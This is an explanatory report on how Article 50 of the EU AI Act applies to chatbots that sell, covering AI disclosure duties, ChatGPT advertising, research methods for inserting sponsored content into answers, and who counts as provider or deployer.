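# Article 50 of the EU AI Act and chatbots that sell: what must be disclosed about the machine and about commercial influence

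## What Article 50 is, and five ways a chatbot can have something to sell

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and to mark or label certain AI-generated content. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph covers chatbots and gives anyone who types a question into one the right to know that a machine is answering, unless this is obvious.

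Chatbots also sell things or help others sell them. OpenAI began showing advertisements to ChatGPT users in 31 European countries three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. A user may know that ChatGPT is a machine and still want to know whether anyone has paid for its recommendations. The rule on disclosing that a chatbot is a machine is new and short, but the rules on disclosing payment are spread across several laws, most of them older than ChatGPT.

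### The Act and the companies it binds

The AI Act is EU Regulation 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions have started to apply in stages since then. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. Much of EU consumer law consists of directives, the other main kind of EU law, which require each member state to pass its own national law.

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices outright, such as most uses of emotion recognition in the workplace. Systems with certain sensitive uses count as high-risk and must meet strict requirements. Article 50 covers a separate category, systems whose danger is that people may not realise what they are dealing with. Most other systems face few duties. The categories can overlap, so a high-risk system may have to meet Article 50 as well. Meeting Article 50 does not prove that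 a system is lawful under the rest of the Act, according to guidelines on the Article from the European Commission, the EU's executive body (*Annex to the Communication to the Commission*, 2026, called "the Guidelines" below).

Every duty in Article 50 falls on either a provider or a deployer, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. So OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, a law firm that drafts its letters with ChatGPT is a deployer, and someone who asks it for a soup recipe at home is neither.

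The roles depend on what a company does with a particular system, and one company can hold both roles. The European Commission gives the example of a business that builds an image generator in-house and then makes deep fakes with it. A company that retrains somebody else's system on new data and launches the result under its own brand also becomes the provider of the new system. An American company that puts a chatbot on the EU market has the same duties as a French one.

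### Four duties

The table condenses the European Commission's *Article 50* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, after the most recent amendments.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What triggers it | What people must be able to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50(1) | Provider | The AI system is meant to interact directly with people, as a chatbot is | That they are interacting with an AI system |
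| 50(2) | Provider | The AI system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text | That AI generated or altered the content, by means of a machine-readable mark |
| 50(3) | Deployer | The deployer uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on people | That the system is in operation |
| 50(4) | Deployer | The deployer uses AI to make a deep fake, or to write or alter text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest | That AI generated or altered the content |

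Emotion recognition means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as an image of a face. Biometric categorisation means using such data to sort people into groups. A deep fake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. A machine-readable mark is a signal that software can detect, such as a watermark or a line of metadata, but that a person looking at the content will normally not notice.

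All four duties have some exception for criminal investigations. The duty to label text on public matters does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The chatbot duty does not apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. EU lawyers call this person the average consumer, and courts have long used the same standard to judge whether an advertisement misleads.

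More than one of these duties can apply to the same chatbot. If it can generate pictures as well as talk, its provider has to meet both 50(1) and 50(2), and a business that publishes a deep fake made with it has to meet 50(4). Under 50(5), people must receive the information in a clear and distinguishable manner, no later than when they first interact with the system or first see the content.

All four paragraphs concern the origin of a conversation or piece of content, or the fact that a certain kind of system is in use. None of them contains the words "advertising", "payment" or "commercial". Paragraph 6 preserves other transparency duties that EU or national law imposes on deployers.

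### When the duties began

Article 50 was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the EU legislature postponed only one of its duties. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of simplifications, amended the Act in July 2026. It gave providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks that Article 50(2) requires. It also set the start of the high-risk rules at December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, published the amendment on 24 July, and the law firm note Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) puts its entry into force three days later, less than a week before the original deadline.

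Since 2 August, chatbot providers have had to inform users that they are talking to a machine, however old the chatbot. Most modern chatbots both converse and generate content, and the European Commission takes the view in its Guidelines that such systems could use the transitional period only for the duty to mark generated content. That duty has applied to older systems too since 2 December.

### How much weight the Guidelines carry

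The Commission published the Guidelines, C(2026) 5054, on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. They have 155 numbered points and contain most of the worked examples that advisers to chatbot companies will use.

In a covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the European Commission said it was approving only the content of the draft Guidelines because the translations were not ready. The Guidelines would apply only from their formal adoption, which would follow once all the language versions existed. They appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November 2026, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's EU documentation centre. By then the duties had applied for more than three months. Companies already had to comply because the duties come from the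 Act, and the Guidelines add none.

The Guidelines will not be binding, even after adoption. The European Commission says this itself, and says that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. It describes the Guidelines as a first interpretation, which it may amend or withdraw. Until the Court of Justice settles the point, a national court could therefore read Article 50 more broadly or more narrowly than the Commission does.

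The Guidelines will probably still have considerable influence in practice. The Commission wrote them partly for the authorities that enforce Article 50, and the Act requires member states to take such guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. There is also very little other guidance for chatbots. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance, but it covers the marking and labelling duties in 50(2) and 50(4). For the duty in 50(1), providers choose suitable measures themselves and take the Guidelines into account, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Guidelines are therefore good evidence of how regulators will behave, and somewhat weaker evidence of what the law means.

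### What is answering, and who gains

AI notices and commercial disclosures are easy to confuse. An AI notice is the information, required by Article 50(1), that a person is interacting with an AI system. A commercial disclosure identifies anyone who has paid for, or profits from, what a chatbot says, so that the user knows whose interests the answer might serve.

A chatbot can disclose that it is an AI without disclosing commercial influence, or the reverse. For example, it can display a large and honest AI notice above a recommendation without disclosing that a manufacturer paid for the recommendation. A sales chatbot with a human name and a friendly photograph could be open about working for that manufacturer and still leave the customer believing that a person is typing. A commercial disclosure can also be incomplete, since a customer who sees only the word "Sponsored" learns that somebody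 paid but not who.

Article 50(1) requires that people be "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". That wording is narrower than the purpose the European Commission gives for it, which is to help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust accordingly. Disclosing commercial influence serves a similar purpose, so people might expect one notice to cover both the AI and the commercial influence. Somebody about to spend €200 would arguably adjust their trust more on learning that the manufacturer had paid for the advice than on learning that software had written it.

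In this report, "commercial embedding" means any way in which a commercial interest is built into a chatbot or its answers, from a labelled advertisement to a hidden instruction to favour a product. The term includes everything that a commercial disclosure might have to cover.

### Five coffee machines

Commercial embedding takes quite different forms, which a single purchase can illustrate. A person in the EU wants a coffee machine for their own kitchen and asks a chatbot which one to buy for under €200. Here are five things that could happen.

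1. A general-purpose chatbot recommends a machine, and a separate advertisement follows underneath, with a label that identifies it as one. The advertiser has paid for the space below the answer, and the payment has no effect on the answer itself. OpenAI describes its own product in these terms: in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), the company promised that advertisements are always clearly labelled, separate from the answers and without influence on them.

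2. A general-purpose chatbot recommends a particular brand in the body of its answer, because the brand has paid for this. There is no label. The sentence that names the brand looks like every other sentence in the answer.

3. The user puts the question to the chatbot on a shop's website. The shop has instructed it to favour the models with the highest profit margin. The instruction is in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running a chatbot gives it and that users normally do not see. No outside company has paid anything.

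4. A chatbot compares machines and ranks them. It earns a commission on each sale that results, and the commission affects the ranking. If the user buys nothing, the company behind the chatbot gets nothing.

5. A seller uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf as well as answering questions. The agent writes to the user, offers a machine and negotiates over the price. The user has not opened a chatbot at all. A message has simply arrived, much as one from a human salesperson would.

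The same AI notice would fit all of these. In the Guidelines, the European Commission suggests the wording "You are interacting with an AI system", which is true of both a chatbot that takes money from a brand and one that keeps its advertisements in a separate box.

In case 1 the money doesn't affect the recommendation, provided the company describes its own system accurately. In cases 2, 3 and 4 the commercial interest can affect which true statements the user reads. Suppose the best coffee machine for this user costs €120. The chatbot may suggest a €190 model instead without saying anything false, since that model is also within the budget and may deserve the answer's praise.

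The source of the money varies too. A sponsored answer is a chatbot answer in which payment has influenced the wording or the choice of products. The unlabelled brand in case 2 is the clearest example. The commission-driven ranking in case 4 also counts, though no manufacturer has bought a particular place in the list. The answers from the shop's chatbot in case 3 are not sponsored, because the shop is only promoting its own more profitable stock, but the advice may be just as slanted.

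Users also have different expectations. Most people in an electronics shop assume that the staff want to sell them something, and discount the advice a little. They may well do the same with the shop's chatbot, but they can know that the shop wants to sell coffee machines without knowing that it has instructed the chatbot to push three particular models. People who consult a general-purpose chatbot have less reason to be on guard.

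Even a suspicious user would learn little from the answers in cases 2, 3 and 4, because they could match, word for word, those of a chatbot with no commercial interest. To tell them apart, the user would need to see the contract with the brand, the shop's system prompt or the ranking method, and customers have none of these. In case 5, the seller's agent sends a message offering a coffee machine for sale, which leaves little doubt that somebody wants to sell one. But the user may not know whether a person or a program wrote the message, or for which company.

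## How payment and sales goals get into a chatbot's answers

A chatbot produces an answer in stages, and a commercial interest can enter at any of them. The company running the chatbot first combines the user's question with its system prompt. If the question calls for facts such as current prices, software searches the web or a product catalogue and adds the results. A large language model then processes all of this text and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Finally, an app or web page displays the answer, possibly alongside other content.

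An advertisement added at the last stage of producing an answer is easy to see and label. Payment that influences an earlier stage can change the text of the answer itself, and then usually only the people who run the system can be sure that it did.

### An advertisement below the answer

ChatGPT's advertisements work as in the first coffee-machine case. The advertiser supplies an advertisement, a maximum bid and "context hints", which describe the conversations where its product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says that these hints are not exact keywords and do not guarantee a place in any given conversation.

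When a user asks ChatGPT about coffee machines, software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for matching advertisements. A language model trained for this task then uses the chat to propose candidates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Filters remove those that don't fit OpenAI's policies or the advertiser's targeting and budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price, and a final check can block an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

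OpenAI describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. If one manufacturer bids $4 per click with a relevance of 0.5 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, the second wins by 2.7 to 2.0. It pays about $2.22 per click, the bid at which its weighted score would equal the runner-up's 2.0. A higher bidder can therefore lose to a lower bidder whose product better fits the conversation.

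Below the reply, the user sees the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description, an image and a link. A different model writes a neutral introduction for each placement.

Outsiders can detect these advertisements without OpenAI's help. AI Beat (2026) summarised a technical analysis that traced them in an ordinary web browser. They arrive in the same data stream as the answer's text, but as separate objects with their own name, so a program could count them. This separation doesn't rule out an effect of advertising on the text itself.

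### Ranking the products before the model writes

A chatbot that recommends products often retrieves a list of candidates first, then writes its answer from that list. The company running it can rank the candidates by suitability alone, or it can also factor in the money it would receive from each manufacturer or sale.

Suppose a €120 coffee machine scores 90 out of 100 for suitability and carries a €2 commission, while a €190 machine scores 84 and carries a €15 commission. If every euro of commission adds half a point, the cheaper machine ends up with 91 points and the more expensive one with 91.5, so the more expensive one is listed first. Nobody has to instruct the model to favour a product, because it writes from a list that other software has already ranked. If that software passes on only the top few products, a good machine with a low commission may not appear in the answer.

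The user sees an ordinary recommendation. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a precise definition of what is hidden here. They define commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π the commercial intervention. The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends the product with the intervention in place, and the second is the probability without it. If the chatbot recommends the €190 machine to 60% of similar users with commissions switched on and to 35% with them switched off, the influence is 25 percentage points.

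The company running the chatbot can measure both numbers, but an outsider normally sees only the first. Someone who knew the commission rates could ask the chatbot hundreds of questions and check whether products with higher commissions came up suspiciously often, but those products might also pay more because they are popular.

Sellers can also influence the list without paying the chatbot company, for example by rewriting their product descriptions to suit the model. Qiu and Mei treat this as a separate problem to be solved through platform security. Disclosure by the chatbot company wouldn't help much, since the company may not know it is happening.

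### Instructions in the system prompt

The cheapest method is to write the sales goal into the system prompt. A shop might instruct its chatbot to mention three particular coffee machines first whenever they fit the customer's budget. This instruction precedes every conversation and influences the model's answers. The shop does not need to build or retrain a model and can update the list of machines in a minute.

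However, this method is imprecise because the instruction does not control exactly how the model carries it out. According to *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), direct prompting often leads to missing or altered brand names. That would matter to an advertiser paying for each mention, though perhaps not to a shop that just wants to sell more expensive machines.

Qiu and Mei call it "self-preferencing" when a platform favours its own products without outside payment, and note that the observable effects can resemble those of paid advertising.

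An outsider can ask the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, but the reply may be a refusal or an invention. A better test would be to rent the same underlying model, give it the same product catalogue with neutral instructions, and compare its recommendations with the chatbot's. The tester would need the shop's catalogue and the name of the model it uses, so a regulator with powers to demand documents could do this much more easily than a customer.

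### An auction for the gaps between sentences

Advertisers can also buy a place inside the answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, designed a way to do this that keeps the advertisement separate from the model's own writing. The model first writes a complete answer without advertising. An auction then places advertisers' prewritten advertisements in gaps between pieces of the text, without changing the original sentences or their order.

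Xu and colleagues have advertisers bid in advance on "genres", broad categories such as hotels or food, because bidding on each conversation would be slow and could expose private questions to advertisers. For every gap, the platform then estimates how likely each genre is to fit the surrounding text. It estimates an advertiser's value for a gap by multiplying the advertiser's value for each genre by that probability and adding the results.

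For example, suppose there is a gap after a paragraph about cleaning coffee machines. The platform puts the probability at 0.7 for kitchen appliances and 0.3 for cleaning products. The gap is worth an estimated €1.46 to a manufacturer that values the genres at €2.00 and €0.20, and €0.97 to a maker of descaling fluid that values them at €0.10 and €3.00. If these are the only bidders and this is the only gap, the manufacturer wins and pays €0.97.

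That payment follows the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, under which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it took part. If the estimates were perfect, no advertiser could gain by bidding anything but its true value. Genres are too coarse to give perfect estimates. For example, a budget airline values a reader planning a cheap family holiday far more than one planning a business trip, but both readers fall under the genre "airlines". Xu and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold approximately, with an error that shrinks as the genres get finer and the estimates of fit improve.

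In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 gaps, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop. To test the estimates of fit, Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings with those of 36 people. The best models' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the human average, where 1 means an identical order. Ratings based on GPT-5 agreed with the rest of the group better than those of 29 of the 36 people did. The method therefore seems fast enough to be practical and fairly good at finding the right spot, although neither test involved real advertisers or customers.

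The platform decides separately from the auction whether to label each advertisement. Because it knows exactly where each advertisement begins and ends, it can check the wording in advance and label it, as Xu and colleagues intend. If it left the label off, an outsider would still have a reasonable chance of noticing, because the same pre-written text would appear in many different users' answers.

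Readers may not want advertisements in chatbot answers, even with labels. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people about them in April 2025, 31 rated them unacceptable and two rated them acceptable. The sample is far too small to reveal much about the public.

### Changing the odds of each word

AdSteer works while a language model generates an answer, without changing the model itself. Before choosing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability. AdSteer raises some of these probabilities so that the answer is more likely to contain a sponsor's keywords. The procedure has four steps.

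1. Each advertisement has a set of "anchors", short phrases that describe what a customer might want. Lin and colleagues give the example of a grammar checker with the anchor "improve analytical writing". When a question comes in, software finds the advertisements whose anchors are closest to it in meaning.
2. The software loads the keywords of those advertisements into a tree of tokens, so that it can follow whether the model is in the middle of writing one.
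3. The model writes normally until it happens to produce the first token of a keyword. If the next token also fits and the keyword is still incomplete, AdSteer starts raising the probability of the tokens that would continue it.
4. A small neural network sets how hard to push at each token and how fast the push should fade. Once the model has completed the keyword or gone in another direction, the pushing stops.

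A push of strength b multiplies the probability of each favoured token by e^b, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. With b = 2, a favoured token that had a 10% chance gets about 45%.

On this description, AdSteer seems mostly to complete brand names that the model has already started. A name of only two tokens gets no push, but the software still records the mention, and the keyword tree holds billing data for completed mentions. An advertiser could therefore pay for a recommendation that the model would have made anyway.

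Lin and colleagues trained the small network with a three-part reward. The network gains points for the commercial value of the keywords in an answer and for using tokens that the unmodified model also ranked highly, and it loses points for moving far from the model's original probabilities. On GEM-Bench, a benchmark for answers that contain advertisements, AdSteer's overall score was on average 14.1% higher than the strongest competing methods' scores. It also used about 22.5% fewer tokens than methods that write an answer and then rewrite it to include the advertisement. Developers could instead retrain the model itself to favour sponsors, but Lin and colleagues object that this is expensive and has to be repeated whenever the list of advertisers changes.

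The same training that makes the advertisement read smoothly also makes it hard to detect. The user sees a brand name in a normal sentence, which is designed to be close to what the model would have written without the sponsorship. Qiu and Mei point to research in which trained classifiers identified machine-written advertisements with high accuracy, but those advertisements were inserted promotional text, which is probably easier to detect than a brand name the model has been nudged to use. The operator has a record of every sponsored keyword, so it could label them all.

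AdSteer also needs access to the model's probabilities and internal calculations. A shop that rents a chatbot over the internet normally has neither, so mainly companies that run models themselves can use this method.

### ChatGPT's advertisements and OpenAI's promise

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, and by 11 August it had added eight more countries, including Canada and South Korea. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI emailed European users on 15 August about the coming advertisements and a revised privacy policy. The European launch followed on 24 August in 31 countries. OpenAI named Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Austria among them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* also lists Ireland, Belgium, Poland and Portugal, among others.

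Businesses in Europe at first had to buy ads through OpenAI's sales team or its partners. They have been able to buy them directly since 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which also put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October the advertising programme had reached 89 countries.

Only adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the rules for the original American test. Advertisements carry a "sponsored" label and may not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics, or in the accounts of users who say they are under 18 or seem to be. Users can see why they got an advertisement, delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. Free users can also opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer messages a day.

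The American test targeted advertisements using the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to advertisements. Elsewhere the system always uses the current conversation, and OpenAI says its use of other ChatGPT data depends on the country and the user's settings. Advertisers can also target by location and by "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means the advertiser's own lists of people, such as past customers.

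OpenAI promises that advertisers never see conversations and receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks. *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October on a product that is in some tension with this promise. StackAdapt, an advertising company that works with OpenAI, lets brands show more advertisements, on television and other websites, to people who saw their ChatGPT advertisement. How StackAdapt matches these viewers is unexplained, so it is unclear whether the product is consistent with OpenAI's promise.

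OpenAI's most important promise here is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the evidence for it is decent but incomplete. OpenAI runs the advertising services, models and code separately from the system that writes the answers. ChatGPT still answers if the advertising side breaks down, as one would expect if the promise were true. But this separation concerns individual answers, and a company could also let commercial interests affect how it trains its model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether OpenAI has tweaked the answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods.

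There is no evidence that OpenAI has done so, and it would risk a great deal of trust. But OpenAI also has a strong incentive to earn more from advertising. In May, Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company was targeting $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026 and $100 billion for 2030.

The Stern Center also doubted that advertisers would settle for a labelled box, and expected advertising to become conversational. That has partly happened. In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The test involves some American advertisers, and OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI,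 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). A user could therefore get an independent answer about coffee machines from ChatGPT and, one click later, be chatting with a manufacturer's sales agent in the same app. How well the user can tell the two apart will depend a lot on the label.

In October OpenAI also announced a US test of image ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. These ads too are labeled and separate from the generated image, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

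### Google, Microsoft, Meta and the companies that abstain

Qiu and Mei compared the major AI services in May 2026, using the companies' own documentation. The table below updates their comparison for ChatGPT and adds the Gemini app. The other companies may have changed their products since the dates given.

| Service | Paid placement | What the company says about it | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
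| ChatGPT | Below the answer; tests of picture advertisements and sponsored agents in the US | Labelled, separate, no influence on answers | October 2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in a session can trigger an advertisement, and an "ad voice" explains the connection | May 2026 |
| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some markets within the AI-written summary | Advertisements come from existing Google campaigns and auctions | May 2026 |
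| Google's Gemini app | None documented | No current plans for advertisements, as of January | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | None documented in the chat | Conversations may be used to personalise advertisements on Meta's other platforms | May 2026 |
| Perplexity | None; users in the US can buy products directly | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | May 2026 |
| Claude | None | No sponsored links, no advertiser influence, no unsolicited product placements | May 2026 |

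Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, come closest to putting advertisements inside an answer. The advertisements are still distinct from the summary, and Google has not documented any payment that changes the summary's wording. Google's statement about Gemini, that it had "no current plans", is much weaker than a promise. It came two days before OpenAI announced its first test, according to Fortune (2026).

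A chatbot can serve advertisers without containing any advertisements. For example, somebody who asks Meta AI about coffee machines may get an unsponsored answer, with no advertisement to label, and then see ads for coffee machines on Instagram.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, makes the firmest promise, which covers both links beside the conversation and influence on the answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, used to sell advertisements but had stopped by August 2026, according to the marketing guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). These commitments apply to the companies' own services. A shop that builds a sales assistant on another company's model can still write a sales goal into the system prompt, unless its contract forbids this.

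### Products on sale and methods on paper

The separate advertisement is by far the best publicly documented of these methods. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that ran an open auction for sponsored text inside generated answers. AdSteer and the auction designed by Xu and colleagues are both research, and publishing a method doesn't mean that anybody sells it. One of the two lead researchers on the auction has an address at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which suggests some commercial interest in the idea.

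Smaller advertising companies use less cautious language than OpenAI. Tortella (2026), in *Advertising Is Ready for Its Big Comeback*, promotes Thrad, an advertising network that serves more than 50 AI services, and writes that an advertisement "can become part of the answer". That could mean unlabelled sponsorship in the text or only a relevant advertisement in a box beneath it. The statement is weak evidence of what users of those services see.

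Much less is public about commission-based rankings and system prompts. The tools for the latter exist, such as Microsoft's "Brand Agents", which Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026) describes as shopping assistants that a business can put on its own website. A retailer has little reason to publish the instructions it gives one, so the lack of documented examples is almost no evidence of how many of these agents favour the products with the highest margins.

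## Which chatbots are covered, who must give the notice, and who enforces it

A shopping assistant on a retailer's website or a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT needs an AI notice if it meets four conditions. The chatbot's provider must give the notice. In the third coffee-machine case, where a shop instructs its chatbot to favour high-margin machines, the shop may or may not be the provider.

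### The four conditions

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. In its Guidelines, the European Commission splits this phrase into four conditions, and a system must meet all of them. Most of the examples below are the Commission's.

| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is an AI system | A chatbot that runs on a language model | An out-of-office email, or a program that sends fixed answers by rule |
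| It is intended to interact | A chatbot, even if it gives only one reply | A spam filter, or a door that opens by facial recognition |
| The interaction is direct | A support chatbot that answers customers itself | A tool that helps support staff write to customers |
| It interacts with people | An assistant for consumers or for professional users | AI systems that exchange data in the background, with no output meant for people |

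The first condition excludes some chatbots that sell. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A shop's website might have a script that asks "Filter or espresso?" and follows a fixed list of rules. That script could steer every customer to the same €190 coffee machine without needing an AI notice.

Either side can start the interaction. In the fifth coffee-machine case, a seller's agent writes to the user first, and Article 50(1) still applies because the user can reply and get an answer. An ordinary advertisement below a ChatGPT answer doesn't interact with anybody, so it needs no AI notice of its own.

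### Recommendations, search and staff who send AI drafts

The European Commission treats two kinds of system as outside Article 50(1): recommender systems, which select and rank items for a user, and AI search that retrieves information without generating or modifying content. A row of "recommended for you" coffee machines therefore needs no AI notice, even if AI chose them and profit margins influenced the choice.

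If a company puts the same ranking software behind a chatbot, as in the fourth case, the user is talking to an AI system and the chatbot needs a notice. The conversation triggers this duty, not the commission that affects the ranking.

AI-written summaries in search results, such as Google's AI Overviews, are harder to classify. They generate text, so the exclusion for search does not fit them. The European Commission accepts that one prompt followed by one reply can be an interaction, but it also excludes route planners that answer once and background tools whose output the user can only read. None of its examples for Article 50(1) deals with search summaries. A summary that invites follow-up questions probably falls under the duty, but it is unclear whether other summaries do.

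Replies that staff write with AI are another borderline case. If an employee asks an AI tool for a draft, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and needs no AI notice. Companies could abuse this by having somebody nominally supervise a chatbot, but the European Commission says the duty to disclose still applies even if a human could step in. Where a service mixes human and AI replies, the AI replies need disclosure unless humans, acting as the customer's main contacts, have "properly reviewed and sent" them.

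It is still unsettled how much review counts as proper. An employee who approves 300 drafts an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to check whether a recommended coffee machine suits the customer, so it would be difficult to call that proper review. But the customer would not know how long the employee spent, and the drafting tool's system prompt could contain the same sales goals as a chatbot's.

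### Why "everybody knows it's a chatbot" rarely works

A provider can omit the notice if it would be obvious to the average consumer that they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission expects the provider to demonstrate this. The provider first identifies its audience, including people it did not intend to reach but could reasonably foresee reaching. It then considers how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is in the circumstances, before judging whether the AI would be obvious to that person.

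A coding assistant available only to professional developers passes the obviousness test fairly easily, because its users know what such tools do and have no reason to expect a human. If a company puts a similar assistant on a public website, the audience probably includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities, so the provider has to assume its users know less.

The European Commission wants the exception read narrowly, because it takes away people's right to be told. It would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction. Consumers may know that chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it, especially if it writes fluently and has a photograph of a person beside its name. The Commission also rules out the exception where the general public can use a system and some vulnerable users would find its nature less obvious,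 as is the case with nearly every consumer chatbot.

The remaining examples are narrow: internal assistants for trained staff, diagnostic tools for health professionals, characters in single-player video games, and AI in home appliances that only helps to operate the appliance. An assistant in a coffee machine that explains how to descale it would therefore need no notice, but a chatbot that sells the machine would. If the assistant also recommended capsules to buy, it would arguably lose the exception, since selling capsules goes beyond operating the appliance.

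National regulators seem likely to follow this approach. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, an explainer from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also assumes that a generally accessible system has vulnerable people in its audience. It adds the example of a specialist technical conference, where a notice is generally unnecessary if participants clearly understand that they are talking to an AI.

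The Commission reads the Act more strictly than its wording requires. The Act refers to an average person, but the Commission in effect protects the users who are most easily confused. A reasonably well-informed adult who opens ChatGPT surely knows that it is a machine, so OpenAI would have a decent argument that ChatGPT needs no notice. A court might read the exception more broadly than the Commission does.

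However, it's not clear that anyone will bring the case. The notice is easy to add, so a company whose chatbot is plainly a machine has little to gain by leaving it out. A company that gives its sales chatbot a human name and face might gain more, but it is then much less obvious that the chatbot is an AI.

The other exception covers AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, unless the public can use them to report crimes.

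### Who counts as the provider of a shop's chatbot

Under Article 50(1), a chatbot's provider must ensure that people receive the AI notice for as long as the system is on the market, whoever deploys it. A shop that only deploys the chatbot does not breach Article 50(1) if the notice is missing, because the duties Article 50 gives deployers do not include this one.

A provider is a company that develops the system, or has it developed, and launches it under its own name. Launching it for the company's own use is enough, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. So a shop can be the provider of a chatbot it has never sold. Releasing the chatbot as free, open-source software does not remove the duty.

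In the third case, whether the shop is the provider depends on how it got the chatbot.

If the shop built the chatbot, or hired an agency to build it to order, and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider, even if it did not train the language model. For example, the Austrian regulator RTR developed a chatbot that answers questions about the AI Act, using a model from Mistral and software that retrieves relevant documents. A shop could do much the same with its product catalogue. A company that supplies only the model has no duty under Article 50(1), which applies to systems, though the Commission encourages model suppliers to help.

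The shop would also be the provider if it retrained an existing chatbot on past sales conversations and launched it under its own brand. The original provider would stay responsible for the original system, according to the European Commission.

It is less clear whether the shop becomes a provider if it changes only the name and logo. *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system*, a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that businesses may become providers by putting their trade mark on somebody else's AI system. Article 25 of the Act says this expressly, but conference slides by Hüger and Radtke (2025) show that the rule concerns high-risk systems, which do not include a chatbot that recommends coffee machines.

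So only the general definition applies to an ordinary chatbot, and it requires development as well as a name. A shop that has only replaced a logo has not developed anything, so it is probably still a deployer. The classification is harder when a supplier develops an unbranded chatbot expressly for shops to sell under their own brands, because the supplier has done the development but the shop has supplied the name. The law firm ICTLC describes the line between provider and deployer as blurry for such "white-label" products.

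### When the shop only writes a system prompt

A shop can also rent a finished chatbot and write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, without changing the software. The European Commission's Guidelines do not settle whether this makes the shop a provider. In their example, a business integrates a chatbot into its existing processes "without the need for modifications or additional components", and the company that supplied the chatbot is the provider. But the Guidelines' discussion of providers and chatbots never mentions system prompts, so it is unclear whether writing one counts as a modification.

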